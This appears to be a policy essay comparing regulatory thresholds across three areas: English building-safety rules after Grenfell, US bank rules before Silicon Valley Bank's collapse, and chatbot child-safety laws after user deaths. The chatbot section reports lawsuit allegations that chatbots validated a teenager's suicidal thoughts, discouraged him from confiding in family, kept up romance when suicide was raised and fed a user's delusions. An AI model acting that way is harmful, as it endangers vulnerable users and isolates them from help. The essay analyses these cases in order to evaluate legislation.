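For tall buildings, the new regulator has added to the wait. By law it should decide gateway 2 applications within 12 weeks for a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one. In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives a median of 20 weeks for new buildings and 32 weeks for repairs to existing ones. Parliament introduced this check because of dangerous cladding, but it was delaying the cladding's removal, with decisions on repairs taking about four times as long as the law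 allows. The delays are shrinking. A year earlier, decisions on repairs took 44 weeks and the regulator approved 32% of the applications, compared with 93% now. Applications made in 2026 are taking 22 to 26 weeks.

The inquiry's final report made 58 recommendations, of which the government accepted 49 in full and nine in principle. The government tracks them together with three left over from the 2019 report. *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists 30 of the 61 as complete, including nine of the 13 on fire and rescue services but only nine of the 28 on the construction industry. The government expects the rest to take until the end of 2029, partly because some need new legislation. It had earlier forecast that 70% of the 58 would be complete by the end of 2026. Meeting that forecast would require completing about 13 more in under four months.

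### Height as a measure of danger

In a hypothetical example, one developer built three blocks in 2015 with the same combustible cladding, but not the type used on Grenfell Tower. Each block has a wheelchair user living on the top floor, in a flat she has owned since it was new.

| | Top floor at 10.8 m, four storeys | Top floor at 17.7 m, six storeys | Top floor at 18.1 m, six storeys |
|---|---|---|---|
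| Registration and safety case | No | No | Yes |
| Who approves replacement cladding | Council or private inspector | Council or private inspector | Building Safety Regulator |
| Ban on combustible materials in the new wall | Grenfell-type panels only | Grenfell-type panels only | Yes |
| Right to an evacuation plan | No | Only if everyone is meant to leave at once | Yes |
| Her bill for removing the cladding | Up to her full share | Nothing | Nothing |

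If the work costs £45,000 a flat, another 20 or 30 centimetres of height could save the first woman the whole sum, because her building would then reach 11 metres. The second and third women's buildings differ in height by 40 centimetres, and the two women would have almost the same journey down the stairs, but only the third can always insist on help with planning it.

Any threshold will produce odd cases like these, but there are good reasons to have one. People in a tall building have further to go to escape, often down a single staircase, and ladders cannot reach the upper floors. Tall blocks are also more likely to have unsafe cladding. The ministry estimates that 26% to 31% of residential buildings of 18 metres or more have or had it, compared with 5% to 9% of those between 11 and 18 metres. In April 2022, when the House of Lords wanted to protect leaseholders in buildings of every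 height, the minister Stuart Andrew replied that there was "no systematic risk of fire" below 11 metres. He also complained that some freeholders were ordering unnecessary work on low buildings at their leaseholders' expense (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

The regulator could not have handled many more buildings. *The Building Safety Regime* (Marler, 2026) reports that by July 2026 it had assessed only about 2,000 of some 15,000 existing high-rises, and that 66% of those assessed had failed. The assessments began in April 2024, so at that pace the remaining 13,000 would take about 15 years. England has another 39,000 to 59,000 residential buildings between 11 and 18 metres, which would take at least 44 years more. The regulator has already given up on working through the full list of high-rises and now concentrates on the most dangerous ones.

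Critics answer that height is a poor guide to which buildings those are. In its final report, the inquiry called a definition based on height alone essentially arbitrary and said that whether vulnerable people lived in a building was more relevant. It asked for an urgent review of the definition. The regulator published the review's findings in December 2025, and the threshold was still 18 metres or seven storeys in November 2026.

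Lower buildings can also have serious fires. In 2019 fire destroyed Richmond House, a four-storey block of 23 flats in south-west London, and badly damaged the Cube, a student residence in Bolton just under 18 metres high. Everyone got out of both, which fits the argument that escape is easier from a lower building, but the residents of Richmond House lost their homes. The ministry's percentages also don't show how many medium-rise blocks there are. It estimates that there are nearly as many unsafe buildings between 11 and 18 metres high (2,800 to 3,700) as above 18 metres (3,100 to 3,700).

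The shortage of inspectors justifies checking tall buildings first, but it is a much weaker reason for the 11-metre limit on help with costs, because capping a leaseholder's bill takes no inspector's time. If, as Andrew argued, low buildings seldom need expensive work, protecting the few that do should be fairly cheap. His point about unnecessary work is stronger, but requiring an independent assessment before anyone sends a bill could address it.

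The government has partly accepted this. In July 2026 it announced that it would prioritise repairs by the risk to residents instead of mainly by height, and it opened a fund for the most dangerous buildings under 11 metres. Leaseholders in these buildings had been facing large bills without the protections available in taller ones (Ahmed, 2026, *Risk, not height, will drive cladding fixes*). The fund took applications for less than eight weeks, from 17 August to 9 October. Only the body responsible for the building or its representative could apply, according to LEASE, an advice service for leaseholders, so a leaseholder with an uncooperative freeholder could not.

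A bill introduced in October 2026 would extend more of the regime to medium-rise buildings and create a register of those between 11 and 18 metres, or with five or six storeys. It would also require owners to assess and repair dangerous outer walls on most older residential buildings over 11 metres. This duty would not cover a four-storey block under 11 metres, however dangerous its walls. Owners who disobeyed an order to do the work could face penalties of up to £500,000. Apps thinks the bill deals passably with owners who refuse to act, but not with the lawsuits and shortages that delay everyone else. BCLP's *Remediation Bill* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the likely date for the enforcement powers and spring 2028 for the register.

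## The Dodd-Frank Act and Silicon Valley Bank: a reform narrowed before the next failure

American banking law also uses size, measured in assets, to decide which banks must follow the strictest rules. Congress set the main threshold at $50 billion in 2010, after the financial crisis, and raised it to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank with about $212 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023.

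The 2008 financial crisis exposed two weaknesses in large banks, which had lent and invested heavily in American mortgages. Many had too little capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or lenders do. They were also short of liquidity, cash and assets that sell quickly, because they had funded long-term loans with money that lenders could withdraw at short notice. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September, lenders pulled back from other firms too, and the government rescued several of the largest.

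The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which is America's central bank and also supervises banks, to write stricter rules for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. Their main purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks*, was to reduce systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure will damage the whole financial system. A bank of this size had to:

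- go through regular stress tests, which estimate its losses in an imaginary recession
- hold enough liquid assets to survive a period of heavy withdrawals
- plan how much capital it would need in bad times
- write a plan for its own orderly closure

The Fed also supervised these banks more closely than smaller ones. The new rules would have applied automatically to Wachovia, a large bank that lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days in 2008. Lehman was not a bank holding company, so a council of regulators would first have had to designate it as systemically important.

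### A higher threshold in 2018

In 2018, a decade after the crisis, members of both parties voted to relax the law. The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the general threshold for stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. This fivefold increase far exceeded the growth of the American economy since 2010, which was less than 40% in cash terms. The Fed could still choose to apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

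The Fed used that power lightly. In July 2018 it raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion. In October 2019 it adopted the "tailoring rule", which sorts large banks into four categories by their assets, foreign business, reliance on short-term funding and other signs of risk. Category I has the strictest rules and Category IV the lightest.

Supporters of relief mainly argued that parts of the response to the crisis had been an overcorrection and had become too burdensome (Perkins, Getter and colleagues, 2018, *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*). Lighter rules for smaller, simpler banks were reasonable, since a $60 billion lender with a simple business does not threaten the economy as a trillion-dollar bank does. But the new threshold also rested on the assumption that the failure of a $200 billion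 bank would do little harm to others.

Jones Day's *President Trump Signs the First Major Financial Services Deregulation Law* (2018) notes that the basic structure of Dodd-Frank remained in place. The 2018 act was therefore a gradual reform, even though it sharply reduced the coverage of the earlier overhaul. The legal scholar John Coffee had warned that financial rules tend to weaken in this way once the public stops paying attention.

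### The run on the bank

SVB served mainly technology companies and the investors who funded them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as start-ups deposited the large sums they were raising from investors. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94% of its deposits were uninsured. Federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so a company with $20 million in its account has good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

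The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. A bond loses value when rates rise because new bonds pay more. For example, a ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 if new bonds pay 4%. Rates rose quickly in 2022, and SVB's customers began to withdraw money just as its bonds were losing value.

SVB's managers had plenty of warning about interest-rate risk. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, the bank had been breaching its own limits on that risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would stay. It also removed hedges, contracts that would have paid out as rates rose.

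On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Together, the two amounts were about 85% of its deposits. In 2008 Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days.

California's regulator closed SVB on 10 March. Two days later, federal authorities promised to protect all its depositors, including the uninsured, because they feared runs on other banks. The Congressional Research Service (2023) argued that the systemic risk came from this fear of contagion, not from SVB's financial links to other firms. When Congress set the threshold in 2018, it underestimated the risk posed by banks of this size.

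### The rules SVB escaped

The Fed's review compared the rules that applied to SVB in March 2023 with those that would have applied if Congress and the Fed had changed nothing.

| | Without the 2018–19 changes | Actual rules for SVB | How SVB would have done under the older rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-bank supervision | From $50 billion in assets | From $100 billion; began in February 2021 | Closer supervision at least three years earlier |
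| Fed stress test | Every year from 2020 | First test due in 2024 | Unknown |
| The bank's own stress tests | Twice a year | None required after 2018 | Unknown |
| Full liquidity coverage ratio | Yes | No | Fail |
| Net stable funding ratio | Yes | No | Pass |
| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale reduce capital | Yes | No | Pass, with less capital |

The liquidity coverage ratio is the strongest evidence that the changes mattered. It divides a bank's easily sold assets by the net cash that the rule assumes would leave in a 30-day crisis, and it must be at least 100%. The Federal Reserve calculated that SVB would have been below 100% at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. Its ratio would have been 73% in September, 91% in December and 83% in February, when the shortfall would have been about $14 billion. The bank would also have had to publish its ratio every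 quarter.

If the $14 billion shortfall was 17% of the requirement, the rule assumed that about $80 billion would leave in 30 days. SVB was facing withdrawals of more than $140 billion in two days. Even if it had met the requirement, it would have run out of liquid assets on the second day unless it could borrow the rest. FedFin (2023), an analysis firm, likewise noted that SVB's ratio would not have looked extremely low, because the rule assumes that most uninsured deposits will stay.

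The full ratio would also have applied to SVB, though because of its foreign exposure rather than its size. Under the older rules, the ratio covered banks with at least $250 billion in total assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB never reached $250 billion in assets, but its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020. The Fed's staff acknowledged that the bank might have kept that exposure below $10 billion to avoid the rule.

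SVB would have passed the other liquidity test, the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's long-term assets with the funding it can rely on over a year. Regulators had not finished that rule by 2019, so the Fed's staff had to assume they would have.

The older capital rules would have made SVB look weaker but still healthy. SVB was allowed to leave unrealised losses, the fall in value of bonds it had not yet sold, out of its capital calculation. The older rules would have required it to count the losses on bonds it classed as available for sale. This would have removed $1.9 billion from its capital and reduced its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still above the basic requirement of 7%. But most of SVB's unrealised losses were on bonds it said it would hold until they matured, and the older rules did not count those losses either. According to a later review, its total unrealised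 losses exceeded its capital.

Stress tests might not have revealed the problem either. The Fed's severe scenarios from 2020 to 2022 described deep recessions with very low interest rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. The bank's own required tests looked more promising because they were supposed to cover its particular weaknesses, and a sharp rise in rates was an obvious scenario to choose. However, SVB's managers were already replacing cautious assumptions with more convenient ones, and might well have done the same in these tests.

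### Weak rules or slow supervisors

When the Federal Reserve (2023) published its review on 28 April, Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank". The Fed also blamed supervisors for missing some risks and acting too slowly on others. It concluded that the 2018 act, the tailoring rule and a less assertive style of supervision had weakened its oversight.

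Critics accepted most of this but disputed the part about deregulation. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, regarded the 2018 changes as largely unrelated to the collapse and put more weight on inflation and the Fed's rapid rate rises. The blog Jabberwocking made little of a 9% shortfall in one liquidity measure. That is fair for December, but the shortfall was 27% in September, and the bank would have been breaking the rule for a year. At the other extreme, the campaign group Better Markets (2023) called the evidence against deregulation "overwhelming" and "indisputable", which is more certainty than the Fed's figures support.

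The critics' best evidence concerns rules that did apply. From July 2022, SVB had to run a liquidity stress test that it designed itself, and it repeatedly failed. These failures broke a Fed regulation, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". They had also noticed weaknesses in its management of interest-rate risk in three successive annual examinations, but did not formally demand improvement until November 2022. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. A stricter rule would have given these supervisors one more breach to act on, but they might not have acted on it.

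On the other hand, the higher threshold affected who supervised the bank. SVB stayed in the Fed's programme for regional banks until February 2021, but under the old $50 billion threshold it would have left at least three years earlier. The regional programme's team had about eight people, and scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also found that the programme had not adapted as SVB became riskier. The team that took over in 2021 had about 20 people, but it inherited satisfactory ratings and was reluctant to overturn them so soon.

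Staff also told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them. In 2021 they dropped a planned enforcement agreement on SVB's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Nobody had ordered this change in supervision in writing, so it is hard to measure. The bankregblog article *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called these conclusions the most interesting in the review and the most nebulous. It is uncertain whether the supervisors of 2016 would have been tougher.

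Michelle Bowman, who took over Barr's role in 2025, wanted an outside opinion on the bank's failure. The first review had taken only about seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to it acknowledged that a longer review might reach different conclusions. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reported in March that the Fed had hired Starling, an external consultancy that specialises in organisational behaviour.

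Bowman announced Starling's first findings in September, though NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) noted that the Fed had not released the full report. Starling found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their delay to unclear authority and a long-standing fear of acting without certainty. It did not blame the 2018 changes or any instruction from Randal Quarles, who was vice chair for supervision when the Fed wrote the tailoring rule.

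Starling's independence is open to question. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reported that Quarles had done work for the firm. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected to this connection and noted that Bowman herself had voted for the 2019 rules.

Even if Starling is right, its finding explains only why supervisors were slow once they had the information. It does not show that SVB would have been equally weak if the full liquidity ratio had applied, or if the large-bank team had arrived in 2018. By March 2022, that team had been in place for only a year.

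In October, Bowman said that none of the 54 serious findings against SVB since 2019 had addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. Yet the 2023 review records six findings on liquidity management in November 2021 and one on interest-rate models a year later. The two accounts agree only if criticising how a bank measures a risk does not count as addressing the risk.

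The older rules pass the first half of the repeat test, because they would have applied to SVB as it was in 2022. The evidence on the second half is mixed. The older rules would probably have led SVB to hold more liquid assets and given supervisors more time, so the bank might have failed later or with smaller losses. But they did not directly limit the interest-rate risk that ruined it. A bank can meet the liquidity ratio with long-term government bonds, which sell easily but lose value when rates rise.

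### Proposals since 2023

In July 2023 regulators proposed rules that they estimated would raise capital requirements by 16% for the banks affected. All banks with more than $100 billion in assets would have had to count unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds against their capital. The industry fought the plan, and in 2024 the Fed outlined a milder version with a 9% increase for the largest banks, but neither version took effect.

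Republicans in Congress thought SVB's failure had been a pretext for the 2023 plan. At a hearing described in the House Financial Services Committee's *Full Committee Highlights Policy Alignment with Prudential Regulators*, Bill Huizenga, the committee's vice chairman, complained of burdens that "had nothing to do with SVB's failure". This was true of the parts of the plan that covered trading and operational losses, but not of the part about unrealised losses.

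The current proposals, published in March, would instead lower the main capital requirement by 4.8% for the largest banks and 5.2% for Categories III and IV, which would include a bank like SVB, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Barr, still a member of the Fed's board, cast the only vote against them. Bowman testified on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish the capital rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Until the Fed finishes them, a bank of SVB's size can still leave its unrealised losses out of its capital.

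The main response to SVB has been a change in how the Fed supervises banks. Examiners now send senior officials monthly reports on unresolved concerns. In October Bowman announced that five regional leaders would take responsibility for supervision, which the 12 regional Reserve Banks now carry out. She blamed the existing committees for delaying decisions and hiding who was responsible. This addresses the slowness both reviews found. However, The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* reports that she has also trimmed the supervisory staff.

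Some thresholds may rise again. In December 2025 another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed raising the threshold for its own governance standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* reports that this would cut the number of banking organisations covered from 31 to five. The standards date from 2014 and were another response to the 2008 crisis, although they did not apply to SVB, which had a state charter.

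The Fed is preparing a proposal to adjust its own dollar thresholds every five years for inflation and economic growth. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026) describes the banks' request for an immediate increase to reflect growth since 2019, followed by automatic adjustments. Their case is better than the one for the 2018 increase, because a fixed threshold gradually covers banks that have grown no faster than the economy, and indexing it would only preserve the rule's original scope.

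Indexing the threshold would also have made little difference to SVB. The bank was growing so fast that a threshold of $140 billion instead of $100 billion would probably have delayed the rules by only a few months. The transition periods delayed them far longer. SVB passed $100 billion in average assets in June 2021, but its first Fed stress test wasn't due until 2024, the year after it failed.

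## Deaths linked to chatbots: laws that begin with children

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant. Both families sued.

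The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), an analysis of a bill that followed these deaths, summarises the families' claims. Setzer's family alleges that a chatbot built to imitate human relationships groomed him and exposed him to sexualised conversations. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. Chat logs quoted in the cases show that both boys told the chatbots about their suicidal thoughts. The logs cannot show that the chatbots caused the deaths, since suicide usually has several causes.

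In the third case, the user killed other people. In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned an account linked to her in June 2025, after automated detection and a human review, but did not tell the police. According to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*, the company said it had seen no evidence of an imminent attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April.

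OpenAI has acknowledged those facts. It also says that it later found a second account, and that under its revised rules it would report the first one today (Bruno, 2026, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*). The rest is in dispute. The province sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September, claiming negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". The province says a single call to the police could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Nobody has established that, or that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to show officials the conversations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss separate suits by the victims' families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where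 damages would probably be much smaller.

### Seven legislative responses

| Measure | Background | Who must comply | Who it protects | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | General concern about companion chatbots | Operators of "AI companions" | Users of any age | 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Several teenage suicides | Operators of companion chatbots | All users, with extra duties for known minors | 1 January 2026 |
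| California's AB 1064 | The Setzer and Raine cases, among others | Operators of companion chatbots | Under-18s | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Australia's age rules | Concern about emotional dependence and suicide | Technology and AI companies | Children | 1 March 2026 |
| California's SB 1119, "Adam's Law" | Adam Raine's death | Operators of companion chatbots | Under-18s | Main duties from 1 July 2027 |
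| New York's second companion law | Concern about chatbots acting as children's friends | Operators of most conversational AI | Under-18s | 1 January 2027 |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Earlier online-safety bills, then Tumbler Ridge | Chatbot services above a size not yet set | All users, with extra duties for children | Still a bill in September 2026 |

California passed several other child-safety acts alongside Adam's Law in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes a four-year ban on selling toys with built-in chatbots for children under 16 and penalties of up to $1 million per child for social media companies that negligently harm children.

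### Whether ChatGPT is a companion

Any law on companion chatbots will cover Character.AI. Raine and the Tumbler Ridge attacker used ChatGPT, which people also use for homework and programming. Whether a law would cover a repeat of either case therefore depends on how it defines a companion chatbot.

New York's first law has the narrowest definition of a companion. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines one as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. To meet the definition, a system must remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and OpenAI could plausibly argue that this exclusion covers ChatGPT.

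The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) instead covers systems that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes a bot only if people use it solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity. This definition very probably covers ChatGPT, and Built In reads it the same way. Adam's Law uses the same definition.

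The second New York law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), removes most of the doubt. It covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, unless its operator offers it only for a narrow purpose and it cannot discuss anything else. Canada's bill would cover publicly available chatbots that can simulate a human-like relationship, which should include ChatGPT if it has enough Canadian users.

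Australian figures show how much a law limited to companion chatbots could miss. Cyber Daily's *AI giants face fines of $49.5m if tech isn't child-safe* (2026) reports a survey by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, in which 79% of children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI assistant or companion, but only about 8% had used a companion. Australia's rules avoid this gap by applying to chatbots that are not age-appropriate, with fines of up to A$49.5 million.

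### What the duties would have changed

Both early American laws require an operator to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which must include referring the user to a crisis service. If these laws had been in force where the two boys lived, this would have been a real change for Setzer. When he raised the subject, the chatbot answered in character and continued the romance. Many companion services may have had the same fault, since eSafety found that most of those it questioned did not automatically refer users to support when they detected self-harm or suicide in a chat.

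The duty would have changed much less in Raine's case. According to Cyber Daily's account of his parents' lawsuit, ChatGPT mostly recommended professional help or a helpline and then kept talking. A suit over the death of Alice Carrier in Montreal in July 2025 alleges something similar. Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* reports her mother's claim that ChatGPT at first directed Alice to help but later echoed her distrust of helplines and pushed her into isolation. SB 243 also requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide-related content, but an operator whose protocol failed could argue that it had complied by having one. SB 243 therefore passes the first half of the repeat test for Raine and probably fails the second.

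SB 243's extra protection for minors had gaps too. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A romantic role-play in text, like Setzer's, could continue without breaking those rules.

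AB 1064 would have gone much further. Operators could have offered a companion chatbot to children only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, among other things. OpenAI would have had to make ChatGPT much safer or keep Raine off it. But until 2027 the bill would have applied only to users the company actually knew were children. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it hours after signing SB 243 because he feared it would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. He promised to work on another bill.

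The result was Adam's Law, which OpenAI publicly supported, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) addresses much of what the two families allege. Operators that admit children must:

- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest or discouraging a child from confiding in an adult
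- turn off long-term memory and notifications by default
- limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting
- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot

When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child, it can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, whenever practicable, only when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. This duty to tell parents is weaker than some reports suggested. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* described it as a requirement to notify them if a child shows signs of distress.

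Raine had shown ChatGPT evidence of self-harm, according to his parents' suit. This second duty could have led to a message to his parents at that point, which might have changed what happened. But a court would first have to decide whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. Adam's Law does better than SB 243 on the repeat test, since it passes the first half and has a reasonable chance of passing the second.

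New York's second law is stricter on paper because it prohibits the harmful output itself. From January 2027, operators may not give minors a chatbot that produces content promoting or facilitating suicide, or that encourages secrecy. Operators must also check users' ages and cannot rely only on a user's claim to be an adult. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

Adam's Law appears to leave a six-month gap in California's protections for minors, in what looks like a mistake. It deletes SB 243's extra duties for known minors, and California acts normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the replacement duties do not start until 1 July 2027. In between, the state will apparently require neither the break reminders nor the measures against sexual content, though the suicide protocol for all users will remain.

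The law's independent audits start even later. Existing chatbots need their first by January 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers many specialist companion services, the kind of product Setzer used, although the law's other duties still apply to them.

### Adults in crisis and people harmed by users

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of them must be adults. California's SB 243 requires a crisis protocol that covers adults, and they can sue over an injury caused by a violation for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York requires a similar protocol, but it applies to ChatGPT only if ChatGPT meets the state's narrow 2025 definition. New York's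 new ban on content that facilitates suicide covers only users under 18.

Laws can reasonably treat adults differently, because an adult may want a flattering or romantic chatbot, and forbidding one interferes with a private choice. That argument is much less convincing for content that helps someone in crisis to die, and legislators could have extended only the ban on such content to adults.

A law that covers only children also leaves out many of the known cases. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about at least six deaths, including two teenage suicides and a murder-suicide, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The same article describes a lawsuit over the death of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his delusions.

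She was a third party, and none of the four American laws in the table would have protected her. The suicide protocols concern the user. Adam's Law requires measures against encouraging violence, but only if the user is a child. The New York State Assembly's earlier bill, *A. 6767* (2025), would have required a protocol for users who expressed possible physical or financial harm to others, and let the people they harmed sue. The duty in the New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025), which became law, covers only suicide and self-harm.

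Because of the same omission, these laws all fail the repeat test for Tumbler Ridge. The attacker was 18 in February 2026, so she may have been 17 when OpenAI banned her account. Even then, Adam's Law would not have required anyone to warn the police.

Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2026, comes closer. It would require chatbot operators to reduce the risk of harmful output, including encouragement of violence, and to interrupt some crisis conversations and direct the user to human help. The crisis protocols would cover violence as well as suicide, and would protect adults. But Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* lists no duty to inform the police. OpenAI had already closed the account, which goes further than interrupting a conversation, so the bill might have changed little. Sharma welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted, according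 to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). She has separately asked for changes to the Criminal Code.

The government expects to need 18 months to set up the new regulator after the bill passes. Mondaq's *Bill C-34* notes that the number of users a service needs before the rules apply is still undefined.

### Telling the police

The law professor Michael Geist opposes using online-safety law to make AI companies report users. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) points out that Canada's previous bill exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for most harmful content. The government added those protections after an earlier plan drew heavy criticism for encouraging surveillance. A conversation with a chatbot is closer to a private message than to a public post, and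 a company can hardly spot dangerous users without analysing what they type.

This objection is strong against a duty to monitor but weaker against a duty to report what a company has already found, since OpenAI's systems had flagged the account and its staff had reviewed it. Even so, a duty to report only what they find could tempt companies to look less carefully, and C-34 would not require operators to search for harmful content.

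Reporting too many users is a separate problem. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack. Software correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users, or about 8,000 people. If the company reported everyone flagged, only about one report in 90 would be about someone planning an attack. Police could not investigate every report properly, and thousands of people would come under suspicion for writing dark jokes or crime fiction.

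Human review can greatly improve these figures. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, the company would send 490 reports, nearly one in five of them about a real attacker. Reviewers would make mistakes in practice, but the Tumbler Ridge account had already reached human review. OpenAI has since lowered its reporting threshold, so it evidently thinks it can report more cases without overwhelming the police.

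That change is voluntary. Bruno, a cybersecurity expert, rejects a duty to report every disturbing conversation but objects equally to a threshold that nobody outside the company can examine. A workable law could do what no law in force does: set a standard for credible threats, require a human decision and let a regulator inspect the cases that fall just short of it.

### Speech and access to help

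New York's second law has drawn the sharpest complaints about speech. It bars chatbots from giving minors "personal opinions", flattery or any suggestion of a personal relationship. Business groups called it unconstitutionally vague and overly broad, according to *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, asks in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The question is fair when, for example, a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that her essay is good. The attorney general can write regulations to clarify the terms, but operators may have to comply before any exist.

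Tech:NYC, an industry group, argues that the law could cut children off from tools that help them learn, as Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports. Opponents of AB 1064 had made a similar argument, saying that a general assistant could always foreseeably say something harmful, since ordinary advice on healthy eating might encourage an eating disorder that the child had not mentioned. The two later laws partly address this objection by letting minors keep using chatbots with certain features removed.

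Some of those removals could make a chatbot worse at helping a child in danger. New York bars the use of information about a minor's mental health from any previous session, or from more than 12 hours earlier. The rule is meant to stop chatbots from exploiting what children confide, but a chatbot that cannot use what a child told it yesterday may miss a crisis that builds over months. California's rule is better because it also limits memory but makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe.

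Notifying parents also carries risks. Some children are in danger from their parents, and the crisis protocol under Adam's Law does not call for a notice that could expose a child to serious harm. The law also requires an operator to tell children with linked accounts that it may notify a parent. Both protections are sensible, though the second may discourage some children from confiding in a chatbot at all.

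### The states' lawsuits

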